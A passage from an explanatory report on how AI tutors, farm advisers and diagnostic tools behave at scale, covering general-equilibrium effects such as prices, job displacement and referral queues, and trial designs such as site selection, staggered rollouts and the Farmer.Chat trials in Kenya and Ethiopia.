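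The loss depends on the elasticity of demand. *Sell Low and Buy High* (Burke, Bergquist and Miguel, 2019) cites experiments in western Kenya that put the local elasticity for maize at about −1.1. At that elasticity, the price falls by about 4.5% and farmers' revenue rises by only 0.2%. If the crop trades at a world price that local farmers are too few to affect, the price doesn't fall and their revenue rises by the full 5%.

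Even a very large trial inside the closed market would not reveal the problem. If half of the farmers get the advice, the total harvest rises by 2.5% and the price falls by 5%. Farmers with the advice sell 5% more grain, so their revenue falls slightly, to 1.05 × 0.95 of its earlier level. Farmers without the advice lose 5% of their revenue. The table again uses an elasticity of −0.5 and compares revenue with what it would be if nobody had the advice.

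| Share of farmers with the advice | Price | Revenue with the advice | Revenue without it | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | No change | +5% | No change | 5% |
| Half | −5% | −0.25% | −5% | 5% |
| All | −10% | −5.5% | −10% (for anyone who ignored it) | 5% |

Both groups sell at the same price, so the gap is always 5% of the untreated farmers' revenue. Researchers would report that the advice raises revenue by 5%, even though no farmer in the second row earns more than before.

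Price changes caused by wide adoption affect estimates of income more than estimates of harvests. Cole and colleagues found that phone advice raised rice harvests in Odisha by 4.1%. A fall in the price of rice would not make that figure wrong unless it also led farmers to plant less. But estimating the extra income from that rice requires a price, and the right one is the price after the service has expanded. When a service reaches over 5 million users, as in Odisha, or 38 million farmers, as India's monsoon forecasts did in 2025, today's price may not be the right one to use.

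### Grain storage and prices in Kenya

Burke and colleagues measured how the effect of a farm programme changes when more farmers take part. In western Kenya, maize prices in major markets typically rise by 25–40% in the several months after harvest. Many farmers still sell immediately because they need cash for school fees, and some buy maize back later at the higher price. The researchers worked with One Acre Fund, a non-profit that supplies farmers with seed and fertilizer on credit, to offer some of its clients a loan at harvest time so that they could store their maize and sell it later.

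Averaged over all the areas studied, farmers who were offered the loan kept about 25% more maize in storage. Their yearly revenue from maize, after interest, rose by about $18, a 29% return on the average loan.

The researchers also offered the loan to more farmers in some randomly chosen areas. About 14% of all farmers there got an offer, compared with 7% elsewhere. The researchers tracked prices at 52 local markets. Where more farmers could store their maize, prices were almost 4% higher soon after the harvest, because less of it was for sale. By the end of the season they were nearly 2% lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Because prices rose less, farmers had less to gain by waiting to sell. In areas with fewer loans, the gain in revenue was about twice the overall average, while in areas with more loans it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

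A difference of only seven percentage points in the share of farmers offered the loan changed the result. This could happen because the markets were small and poorly connected. Burke and colleagues point out that the two kinds of area would have had the same prices if traders could have moved maize between areas at no cost.

Farmers without loans may also have benefited from the steadier prices. In the year before the study, 40% of the farmers had only bought maize and another 35% had both bought and sold it, so a lower price late in the season would help many of them. Taking their estimates at face value, Burke and colleagues calculate that 81% of the total gains in the areas with more loans came from these price changes. The figure is very uncertain, because the gain per household was so small that detecting it reliably would have taken a sample more than 32 times as large. If it is roughly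 right, comparing borrowers with their neighbours would show almost no effect in the areas where the programme did the most good.

The loan did not involve AI, but the benefit of an AI adviser that told farmers when to sell would depend on the same prices. The first users could profit from waiting for a better price, but if most farmers got the same advice, much of the price rise they were waiting for would disappear. Researchers who tested the adviser on a few hundred farmers would then find a larger gain per user than a national service could deliver.

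### A fertilizer subsidy for all of Uganda

Economists use models to estimate the national effects of a farm programme because no experiment can give the programme to half of the world's countries and compare them with the rest. Bergquist, Faber and colleagues (2022) built such a model for *Scaling Agricultural Policy Interventions*. It covers about 4.5 million Ugandan households, with data on where they live, what they grow and buy, and what it costs to move crops between markets. The researchers used earlier experiments to estimate how farmers and buyers respond to prices, then simulated a subsidy that pays 75% of the cost of fertilizer and improved seed.

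When only 2.5% of the people in each rural parish got the subsidy, their real incomes rose by 4.4% on average. When all rural households got it, the same people gained 3.6%. The average gain fell by about a fifth, much less than in the closed-market example.

The changes for particular groups were larger. Farmers with a lot of land gained 8% from the small programme but 6% from the national one, because the crops that need fertilizer and improved seed became cheaper, and these farmers already used more of both. Farmers with little land gained 2.5% from the small programme and 4% from the national one, because many of them also work for wages on other people's farms, and wages rose. A ministry that looked only at the small programme would conclude that the subsidy mainly helps better-off farmers, and would underestimate how much it helps poor ones.

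The differences were largest in remote areas, where trade with cities and neighbouring countries does less to hold prices steady. The size of the area the programme covered also mattered. When Bergquist and colleagues simulated a subsidy for everyone in a subcounty but nobody outside it, the average gain did not fall. Uganda has about 800 subcounties, and each can sell its extra crops to the rest of the country. So even a trial covering a whole subcounty could miss an effect that appears when the entire country takes part.

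These results come from a model, and Bergquist and colleagues find that they depend on how easily farmers can change what they produce. An AI advisory service might also have different effects from a subsidy. For example, it could recommend different crops to different farmers, so that no single crop became much cheaper.

### Wages when skills become common

An AI tutor could affect wages the way farm advice affects prices. Employers pay more for scarce skills, so if a whole generation learns more mathematics, each person's extra skill may be worth less.

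Heckman and colleagues simulated this for college education in the United States. In their model, a $500 tuition subsidy raises college attendance by 5.3% if wages stay the same. But a larger supply of graduates lowers their wages relative to other workers', which gives young people less reason to go to college. Once wages adjust, attendance rises by only 0.46%.

The result depends on how well young people foresee the change in wages. When Heckman and colleagues assumed that students look only at current wages, the short-run increase in attendance was much closer to 5.3%. The model also covers college attendance rather than test scores, so a tutor's effect need not shrink by the same proportion. But it gives another reason to distrust forecasts that turn the Port Loko test gain into higher lifetime wages, because they use the wages that skilled adults earn while their skills are still fairly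 scarce.

Acemoglu (2010), in *Theory, General Equilibrium and Political Economy in Development Economics*, makes the general argument that effects of this kind can offset or even reverse the result of a small study. Prices and wages change when a large policy makes something more plentiful. He cites a school-building programme in the Palestinian territories, after which the extra pay for educated workers dropped sharply.

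Gains can also come at someone else's expense. If a small study finds that firms with better access to credit grow faster, those firms may be taking customers from firms without it. When every firm gets credit, they can't all grow this way, and total output may hardly rise.

Technology can also change in response to a policy, which may make the policy's effect larger or smaller. The number of American college graduates grew quickly from the late 1960s, yet their wage advantage rose sharply from the late 1970s. Acemoglu argues that the large supply of skilled workers encouraged companies to develop technology that used them. If AI tutors greatly improved people's mathematics across a country, it might likewise attract employers who need that skill, so we can't assume that the skill would lose value.

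### Job-seekers who lose out to others

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) measured this kind of competition directly in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects*. The French government paid private agencies to help unemployed young graduates find work, and each graduate had a personal adviser who was supposed to meet them every week. Crépon and colleagues warn that such help may just lead to "a game of musical chairs" if there are only so many jobs.

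To find out, they randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job-seekers to be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose which job-seekers would get the offer. After eight months, job-seekers offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who were not. An ordinary trial would have included only this comparison, and the programme would have been judged a success.

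But job-seekers in those areas who weren't offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas with no programme. People who were offered help were only about 0.4 points more likely to have one than those in areas with no programme, so most of the apparent benefit came from harm to the comparison group. J-PAL adds that only 35% of those offered help took it up, so the rest faced the extra competition without an adviser. The advantage over other job-seekers in the same areas was gone after twelve months.

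The estimate of displacement is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. If competition were the cause, one would expect displacement to grow with the share of people offered help. Crépon and colleagues could not show that it did, though the trial may have been too small to detect this. The differences between places fit their explanation better, because displacement was greatest where jobs were scarce. J-PAL puts it at 7.7 points in the most competitive markets. Earlier studies of a British youth programme and an online job marketplace had found little sign of displacement.

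### Exam places

Many education systems award places at selective schools and universities by exam rank. The number of places is fixed, so a student who moves up the ranking takes a place from someone else. AI tutors could have much the same effect in these systems as the French job advisers had on job seekers.

Suppose that 10,000 students compete for 2,000 places and that their scores follow a bell curve. An AI tutor raises the score of anyone who uses it by 0.25 SD, about as much as in Port Loko. If 100 students get the tutor, their chance of a place rises from 20% to about 28%, so about eight more of them get in, displacing eight others. The chances of the other 9,900 students hardly change, so a trial would find an 8-point gain from the tutor.

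| Share of students with the tutor | Chance of a place with the tutor | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 28% | 20% |
| Half | 23.5% | 16.5% |
| All | 20% | 14% (for a student who lost access) |

The number of places stays at 2,000 however many students have the tutor. When everyone has it, each student's chance is back to 20%, although they all know more mathematics. Parents would still have a strong reason to pay for it, because a child without it would fall behind.

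A tutor can also change who gets the places, which a ministry may care about more than the average score. In Port Loko, students with higher starting scores gained more from Gemini, so giving it to everyone would probably leave the ranking much as it was. The Python tutor seemed to help beginners more, so it might let some weaker students overtake stronger ones. If only schools with good internet can use a tutor, their students will gain places that would have gone to students elsewhere.

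The AI tutor trials described earlier measured test scores and grades, so these effects on places are inferred from how rationing works. In a similar example from Acemoglu, the size of the schools limits the total years of education students can get. Researchers might find that students who pay less for school stay longer, but a subsidy for everyone could not increase the total unless the schools expanded. Similarly, governments can create more university places when more students qualify. If the exam had a fixed pass mark instead of a fixed number of places, 28% of students would pass with the tutor, and universities would need almost 40% more places.

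### Referral queues

In medicine, the fixed quantity is often specialists' time. Suppose that 20 clinics share a specialist department that can see 100 patients a week, and that together they refer 90. A diagnostic aid finds more disease and raises referrals by 20% at each clinic that uses it. If one clinic tests it, the department gets about one extra patient a week and has time to see them.

If all 20 clinics install the tool, they refer 108 patients a week. The queue then grows by eight every week, and after a year more than 400 people are waiting and the delay is about four weeks. Seriously ill patients wait along with those the tool flagged by mistake. Even if only half the clinics used it, the department would get 99 referrals a week, and a few busy weeks would be enough to create a long queue.

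A trial comparing these two groups of clinics would not detect the delay, because patients from both would join the same queue. It would show that the tool finds more disease, but not that patients in the comparison group waited longer for treatment than they would have without the trial. This resembles the farm example, with waiting time in place of price.

If clinics in Thailand screened all 4.5 million people with diabetes for eye disease once a year and referred 31.5% of them, the rate at the nine sites studied by Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, each of the country's 200 retinal specialists would get about 7,000 referrals a year, or 28 per working day. In practice, general eye doctors could see some of these patients, and AI would save specialists the time they now spend checking photographs. The study measured the tool's accuracy and the referral rate, but the effect on national queues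 is an extrapolation.

Low follow-up can also hide a shortage of specialists. In the Punjab screening programme, most of the referred patients whom researchers could reach had not seen an eye doctor as advised. If the programme got them to go, it would help a larger share of the patients it flagged, but local eye clinics might not be able to treat them all.

A tool that reduces unnecessary referrals would free appointments for everyone, including patients whose clinics don't use it. If radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial used the time AI saved them to examine patients outside the trial sooner, those patients would benefit too.

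### When wider use helps

Some programmes do more good when more people take part. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of a charity giving about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. In the peak year, the transfers equalled more than 15% of the local economy in the villages that received them. That much new spending could have driven up prices and left everyone else worse off.

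Prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more, mostly because they earned more in wages. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50. They suggest that many businesses could serve more customers without hiring people or buying equipment. The average shop or workshop had only about two customers an hour, and a mill owner who had been waiting for customers could grind more grain.

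By then, spending had risen by roughly as much among households without transfers as among those with them. A study that only compared the two groups within the same villages could have concluded that the money did little. Businesses also benefited from transfers to neighbouring villages, so even comparing villages with and without transfers would have missed part of the gain.

These figures can't be applied directly to an AI tool, because it doesn't hand out money. But if an advisory service helped farmers earn more from a crop sold at a world price, they would probably spend some of the extra income locally. The effect on their neighbours would depend on whether local businesses had spare capacity, as they seem to have had in Kenya.

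General-equilibrium effects are also small when a programme is small compared with its market. A single district that adopts an AI tutor will hardly change national wages, and a region that uses an advisory service and exports most of its coffee can grow more without changing the world price. Either tool could have a larger effect if many countries adopted it at once, which may happen if it comes with software that schools and farmers already use.

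Many benefits don't depend on outranking anyone. A woman who understands percentages can compare two loans just as well if her neighbours also understand percentages. If there are enough beds and staff, treating one patient's sepsis in time doesn't make another patient less likely to recover. When a disease is infectious, treating one person also protects others.

In education, how much of a trial's result remains once everyone has the tool depends on the balance between these benefits and competition for places and jobs. Suppose that a tutor raises its first users' later earnings by 4%, half from doing better work and half from getting jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else. If everyone has the tutor, and better work still earns the same reward, the average gain is 2%. An end-of-term test score cannot show this split. To measure it, researchers would have to follow students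 into work and find out what happened to the people they competed with.

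## Evaluation designs that make results easier to transfer

A ministry that relies on a result from elsewhere has to assume whatever the trial did not test. Researchers can reduce the number of these assumptions by planning for transfer before the trial starts. The table lists the main designs and the assumptions each one helps to check.

| Design | Premise it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
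| Deliberately chosen sites | People and places respond alike after adjustment | Unrecorded differences, and sites that refuse |
| The same trial in many places | People and places respond alike after adjustment | Why effects vary |
| Delivery by the organization that would run the full programme | The tool is the same, and delivery survives expansion | Whether a poor result reflects the tool or its delivery |
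| Different shares of people treated in different areas | The effect does not depend on how many others have the tool | Effects that reach beyond the areas studied |
| Staggered rollout with a retained comparison group | The period is typical, and delivery survives expansion | Effects that appear after the last group starts |
| Local validation before use | Local conditions are the same | Whether accurate output improves outcomes |
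| Usage logs | The tool is the same | Which part of it caused the gain |

None of these designs can correct for a badly chosen outcome. If an end-of-term test measures the wrong skill, a trial that uses it at fifty sites still will not show whether students learned the right one.

### Choosing the sites

The early Opower trials showed that results from volunteer sites can be misleading. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) describes one remedy, which is to divide all eligible sites into groups, such as urban and rural, and draw some from each at random. This requires data on every eligible site, and some of the chosen sites will still refuse.

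A lottery can also produce an unrepresentative sample when the budget covers only a few sites, because three districts drawn at random could all be wealthy. Naoki Egami and Diana Lee propose choosing sites deliberately, using what they call synthetic purposive sampling. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as a search for a few sites whose characteristics, averaged with suitable weights, match those of the places where the programme might go.

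Suppose that the internet works 20% of the time in one district and 90% of the time in another, and that an AI tutor raises scores by 0.05 SD in the poorly connected district and 0.30 SD in the well-connected one. In the target district, the internet works 40% of the time. Giving the poorly connected district a weight of 0.71 and the other a weight of 0.29 produces the same average, so the forecast is

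0.71 × 0.05 + 0.29 × 0.30 ≈ 0.12 SD

This is right if the effect rises steadily with connection quality. If lessons fail wherever the internet works less than half the time, the true effect is probably closer to 0.05 SD.

Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when effects may differ a lot between places, forecasting from the single most similar site can be safer than averaging several. Averaging reduces sampling error but includes sites that are less like the target. Their method chooses trial sites so that every target is similar to at least one of them. In one application with 41 sites, a laptop could find the best ten in seconds, out of more than a billion combinations. The computation is easier than the step before it, in which researchers must state how much the effect could differ from one place to another.

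Evidence is mixed on whether choosing study sites deliberately works better than choosing them at random. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) used data on mobile money in South Asia and found large losses when policy relied on randomly chosen sites, or on the sites with the largest expected effects, instead of the sites its method selected. The method uses an economic model to predict how effects will differ between sites, so its advantage depends on that model. In *AExGym* (2024), a method that chose sites by their recorded features did worse than random choice at predicting the direction of microcredit's effects elsewhere, though this was a hard test because most of those effects were close to zero.

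If a pilot has to stay in one area, researchers can at least choose a typical one. *A Practical Guide to Designing Scalable Evaluations*, from the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), describes a remedial teaching programme in an African country that could afford to pilot in only one district. IPA and the ministry used national records to pick education zones whose schools were close to the national average. Such a pilot is a reasonable guide to the average effect, but it can't show how the effect changes in much poorer or richer zones.

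### The same trial in several places

Running several smaller trials can be more useful than running one large one. Suppose that true effects vary between countries with a standard deviation of 0.15. Researchers can afford either one trial with a standard error of 0.058 or four trials in different countries, each a quarter of the size and with a standard error of 0.115. The typical errors in estimating the average effect across countries are:

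- one large trial: √(0.058² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.16 SD
- four small trials: √(0.115² + 0.15²) / √4 ≈ 0.09 SD

Unlike the large trial, the four trials also give a rough idea of how much effects vary, but only if they test nearly the same thing.

Fab AI and Google are building a collection of this kind around Guided Learning. In *Pre-Analysis Plan*, Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman describe a trial of the tool in Indian physics and chemistry lessons as part of a "multi-site portfolio". The trial takes place in the City Montessori school network, which is also hosting the Indian mathematics trial. Comparing the two could therefore give some idea of whether the tool helps more in science or mathematics, though they use different tests.

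### Testing ordinary delivery from the start

Researchers usually test whether an idea works under good conditions before asking whether it can expand. List proposes reversing this order. According to the Australian National University brief *Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy ‘voltage drops’*, researchers would first imagine the programme fully implemented, then design the first experiment around the staff, budget and participants that the full programme would have.

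IPA advises researchers to work out how a national programme would recruit, identify everyone it would accept, and draw the pilot's staff from that pool at random. A trial of Guided Learning along these lines might assign each ministry technician as many schools as they would cover in a national programme, instead of placing a monitor in every school.

IPA reports that community volunteers who gave remedial lessons in Ghana produced strong results, but that the government found it difficult to keep paying for them. Having ordinary teachers give the lessons was more feasible, and a later trial tested ways for school managers to support those teachers. Testing the teacher-led version earlier would have been more useful to the government.

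A poor result is hard to interpret when an AI tutor is tested only under ordinary conditions. If scores don't rise, the tutor may be useless, or the internet may have failed too often for anyone to use it. Adding a group of schools with extra support helps separate these explanations. If the tutor raises scores by 0.25 SD with a monitor in each school and 0.10 SD with ordinary support, a ministry should plan for 0.10 SD. It can also work out whether the extra 0.15 SD is worth the cost of the monitors.

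J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a Kenyan pilot that delivers AI farm advice through existing farmer service centres. Researchers randomly assign the local agents who serve farmers to work as usual or to use AI for both advice and coordination. The full trial will add a group that uses AI only for advice, which should show whether the coordination is worth keeping. Using what already exists may also help a programme last. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) cites research on public-sector pilots which found that agencies were more likely to continue projects that relied on existing infrastructure.

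### Varying how many people have the tool

Researchers can test the effects of wide use by randomly varying the share of people in each area who have the tool, as the French job-search trial did. Comparing people without the tool in partly covered areas with people in uncovered areas shows the spillover. Comparing fully covered areas with uncovered ones shows the total effect, including any fall in prices like the one in the grain example.

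The economists Karthik Muralidharan and Paul Niehaus have argued for experiments large enough to capture such effects. These experiments are expensive because their precision depends largely on the number of areas they include. Even with 235 labour markets, the French trial estimated displacement imprecisely. IPA suggests a cheaper design that assigns the tool to whole villages or markets and measures only the total effect. Both designs assume that the effects stay inside each area. A district may contain most of a grain market, but students from every district compete in a national university entrance exam, so no trial in a few districts can show what happens when students nationwide have an AI tutor.

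### Staggered rollouts

Most governments cannot train every teacher or equip every school at once, so they can use a lottery to decide which schools start first. For example, a ministry with 600 schools could add an AI tutor to 150 of them each year. In the third year, it could compare the 450 schools that have the tutor with the 150 that are still waiting. By then, unlike in a one-term pilot, the programme is large, the ministry's own staff are running it, and the data cover three school years.

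The comparison disappears in the fourth year, when the last schools start. The ministry therefore has to decide in advance how long to keep a comparison group and how large to make it. Compared with an even split, holding back 150 of the 600 schools makes the standard error only about 15% larger, but holding back 60 makes it about 67% larger.

Staggered rollouts make some comparisons misleading. Schools that started two years ago may still be improving, so analysts should compare new starters with schools that have not started yet. Later starters may get a newer model, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an update from the effect of experience. The waiting schools may begin to use general AI assistants, so the comparison condition can change from year to year.

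### Local checks and usage logs

Local validation can show whether a tool is accurate with a hospital's own patients or a district's own curriculum before anyone relies on it. Usage logs show how people use the tool afterwards. In Tennessee, they showed that students seldom wrote to Khanmigo, which the average test score could not have shown. But logs alone don't establish which part of a tool works.

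In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google's researchers say they want future trials to link particular tutoring moves to what students learn. Trials that only observe which moves each student happens to get will have the same problem, which the researchers could avoid by assigning the moves at random.

Eedi, a British education company, takes that approach in a trial with Google DeepMind. Eedi's *Launched* describes the 12-week study of 1,525 students in 10 UK secondary schools. Some students get an AI tutor that is given the question they got wrong and the misconception that probably caused the mistake. Others get an AI tutor that also has information about them. The rest get either a human tutor or only exercises and videos. Because a lottery assigns students to these groups, it will be reasonable to credit the extra information if students learn more when the AI has it. However, a human tutor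 checks every AI message before a student sees it, so the results will apply to supervised AI and may not hold for an AI tutor working alone.

### Guidelines for AI trials and the validity case

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines and a template for stating results. For the Port Loko study, the completed template would read roughly: "Among students aged 13 or older in 12 schools, assignment to Guided Learning raised mathematics scores by an estimated 0.258 SD (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488) over about eight weeks, compared with standard lessons. Applying this result to other students, schools or versions of the tool requires additional evidence." A minister who read this would be less likely to assume that the result applies to AI tutors in general.

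The guidelines also tell researchers to record participants' experience with AI before the lottery. Researchers could then reweight the result for a population with less experience. They should also plan subgroup comparisons in advance, because testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the average effect.

For new claims about AI, the guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The headline result from Port Loko, with a *p*-value of 0.029, would not meet it. The stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detecting an effect. The money for those extra participants might be better spent on a trial in another country if the aim is to learn whether the result transfers. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves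 studies.

Mukundan and colleagues focus more on what happens between a trial and a deployment. They want institutions that rely on AI for important decisions to prepare a "validity case", which sets out each claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the use they can justify. The developer provides evidence about the tool, and the institution deploying it has to explain why that evidence applies locally. The document also lists changes that require a new check, such as a different model, patient population or workflow, and names someone who can suspend the tool. If the evidence supports only part of the claim, the institution has to narrow the use, gather more evidence or wait.

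The seven premises could provide the headings for such a document. A clinic network that wanted to copy AI Consult from Kenya would have to state, under the premise about the tool, whether it planned to use GPT-4o or a newer model. Under the premise about outcomes, it would have to report that the randomized trial found better clinical notes but no clear reduction in treatment failures. That result could justify using the tool to support clinicians while monitoring patients, but not cutting the number of clinicians. Mukundan and colleagues accept that their proposal is untested and that completing the form guarantees nothing by itself.

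### Farmer.Chat in Kenya and Ethiopia

Two trials of Farmer.Chat, one in Kenya and one in Ethiopia, combine several of these designs. The non-profit Digital Green developed the app, which the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) describes as an AI assistant that gives farmers free advice in their own languages. Farmers can ask questions by text, voice or picture. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that over a million farmers use it. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is the registration for the Kenyan trial, and the AEA RCT Registry (2026) gives the plan for the Ethiopian one under the title *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*.

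| | Kenya | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 600 in Nakuru County | 317 in 15 districts of Oromia |
| Planned sample | 3,000 observations | About 2,600 farmers and 317 extension agents |
| Groups | App, motivational video, both or neither (150 villages each) | Agents trained (106 villages), agents trained and encouraged to sign up farmers (106), or neither (105) |
| Main outcomes | Use of advice, knowledge, farming practices and decision-making | Use of the app, knowledge, confidence, farming practices and productivity |
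| End date | March 2027 | January 2028 |

Both registry entries list the trials as ongoing and give no results. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 Kenyan users, but a survey of users has no comparison group and can miss people who tried the app and stopped using it.

In Kenya, the research team helps farmers install the app and shows them how to ask useful questions. In April 2026, the team added a test of wider use to the plan. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 100 of the 300 villages with the app will also get the village-wide sign-up sessions that Digital Green normally runs. Another 100 will hold meetings where users share their experiences, and the rest will get nothing further. The results could show whether farmers benefit more when their neighbours also use the app, though the researchers call this part exploratory. The trial covers only two seasons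 and one county, so it can't show how much the effect varies from year to year or across Kenya.

The Ethiopian trial is more useful for studying delivery. Extension agents, who advise farmers in their villages, could use the app to improve their own advice even if most farmers never open it. Researchers can estimate what signing up farmers adds by comparing the two groups with trained agents.

Suppose Tanzania's agriculture ministry wants to use these results. If Tanzania has enough agents but few farmers with suitable phones, the Ethiopian villages where only agents were trained are the most relevant. If farmers have phones but rarely see an agent, the Kenyan trial is a better guide. The ministry could not determine which approach is better by comparing the Kenyan and Ethiopian effects, because the countries, crops and seasons also differ.

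The ministry would need several measurements of its own:

- how many farmers and agents have a suitable phone and a connection
- what seed, fertilizer and advice farmers use now
- whether nearby shops sell what the app recommends
- how often the app answers local questions correctly
- how many farmers still use it several months after signing up

The ministry should also compare rainfall during the trials with long-term records from the same places. Rural 21 reports early signs that voice matters most for farmers with less education, and that women benefit from a simpler introduction with help from peers, so the ministry should also record farmers' education and sex. To check accuracy, local agronomists could mark the app's answers to 300 typical questions. If 15 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 8%. The ministry would then have to consider how harmful the errors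 could be, since a wrong pesticide dose matters more than a slightly late planting date.

With these measurements, the ministry could decide in advance which trial result would change its mind. In this invented example, signing up a farmer costs $3, and a farmer who switches to better seed earns an extra $60, so the programme breaks even if 5 of every 100 farmers switch because of it. Suppose that 80% of Kenyan farmers offered the app use it, compared with 40% in a Tanzanian pilot, and that only users respond. The Kenyan trial would have to increase the share of farmers who switch by at least 10 percentage points for the ministry to expect a 5-point increase in Tanzania. If the trial found a 6-point increase, the ministry should expect only 3 points and hold off unless it could raise use to about two-thirds of farmers.

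The Ethiopian result could change which method the ministry chooses. If farmers do about equally well whether or not the agents sign them up, the ministry could start by training agents. If neither group improves, the app's usage records would help explain why. Low use would suggest a problem with delivery, while high use without a change in farming would suggest that the advice was unhelpful or that farmers couldn't afford to follow it.

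A finding of no significant effect on income should not change the decision by itself. The Ethiopian trial has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 21% in farm revenue. The phone service in Odisha raised harvests by only about 4%, and if the app raised revenue by that much, the trial would have less than a 10% chance of a significant result. The plan's figures for farming practices are harder to interpret. It equates 0.17 SD with 3.5 percentage points for fertilizer use, but if 45% of farmers use fertilizer and the outcome is yes or no, 0.17 SD is about 8 points. If 8 points is correct, the trial could easily miss an effect big enough to justify a cheap app.

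### Fast trials and long ones

The Center for Global Development notes that a randomized trial can take two years or longer, by which time the AI model it tested may no longer be available. Both Farmer.Chat trials last more than a year and a half. The Port Loko study took about seven months from the first lessons to the published report.

Google argues for short trials because schools are already deciding whether to use AI and have little evidence to go on. Ghahramani writes that the company plans trials in more countries and is releasing a playbook to help others run faster ones. This is a good way to learn how effects vary between places, if the trials are similar enough to compare. Faster trials also let researchers test models before they are out of date.

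Some effects take time to appear or disappear. An eight-week trial can't show whether students will still remember the material a year later, whether they lose interest in the tutor, or whether doctors lose skills. Researchers running a farm trial have to wait for the harvest. Google's researchers describe short trials as a complement to longer research. As a compromise, researchers can publish early results but keep the comparison group and test everyone again after a year. Brookings' *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up* recommends building evidence in stages, with quick tests of feasibility for new tools. Long trials can then concentrate on tools that people actually use.

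Long trials are also more useful when they study something that changes more slowly than the model. The exact effect of Farmer.Chat in 2026 may soon be out of date, but whether farmers need an agent's help to use such an app will probably remain a useful question for longer. An app that was much easier to use could change the answer.

A ministry can sometimes start a small rollout and measure the results instead of waiting for a foreign trial. Suppose a tool has a 60% chance of being worth $1,000 a year to each of 1,000 schools and a 40% chance of costing each of them $1,500 a year. Adopting it everywhere has an expected value of zero. If the ministry gives it to 100 randomly chosen schools for a year, the expected value that year is also zero, but the ministry learns whether to expand the rollout. If the measurement is correct, the expected gain from the second year onward is 0.60 × $1,000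 × 1,000, or $600,000 a year. A foreign trial that takes two years would delay that gain by a year, and its result might not apply locally. The local rollout is the better choice if measuring it costs less than $600,000.

This reasoning works best when the tool is cheap, mistakes are easy to reverse, and the outcome appears quickly. It also requires a comparison group. Wilder and Zhou criticise their own field for rewarding deployment without rigorous evaluation, which they think encourages researchers to "toss ML models over the fence". If the ministry rolls out the tool to schools that volunteer, without a lottery, it could remain as uncertain as before.

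Farmer.Chat meets most of these conditions. A country whose planting season starts in March 2027 will not have the Kenyan results in time, but it could check the app's answers, offer the app in a randomly chosen half of one district's villages, and compare what farmers plant in the two halves. The ministry has more reason to wait before adopting a sepsis alarm that might delay treatment or a tutor that requires buying a million tablets, especially if a trial in a similar place will have results within a few months.
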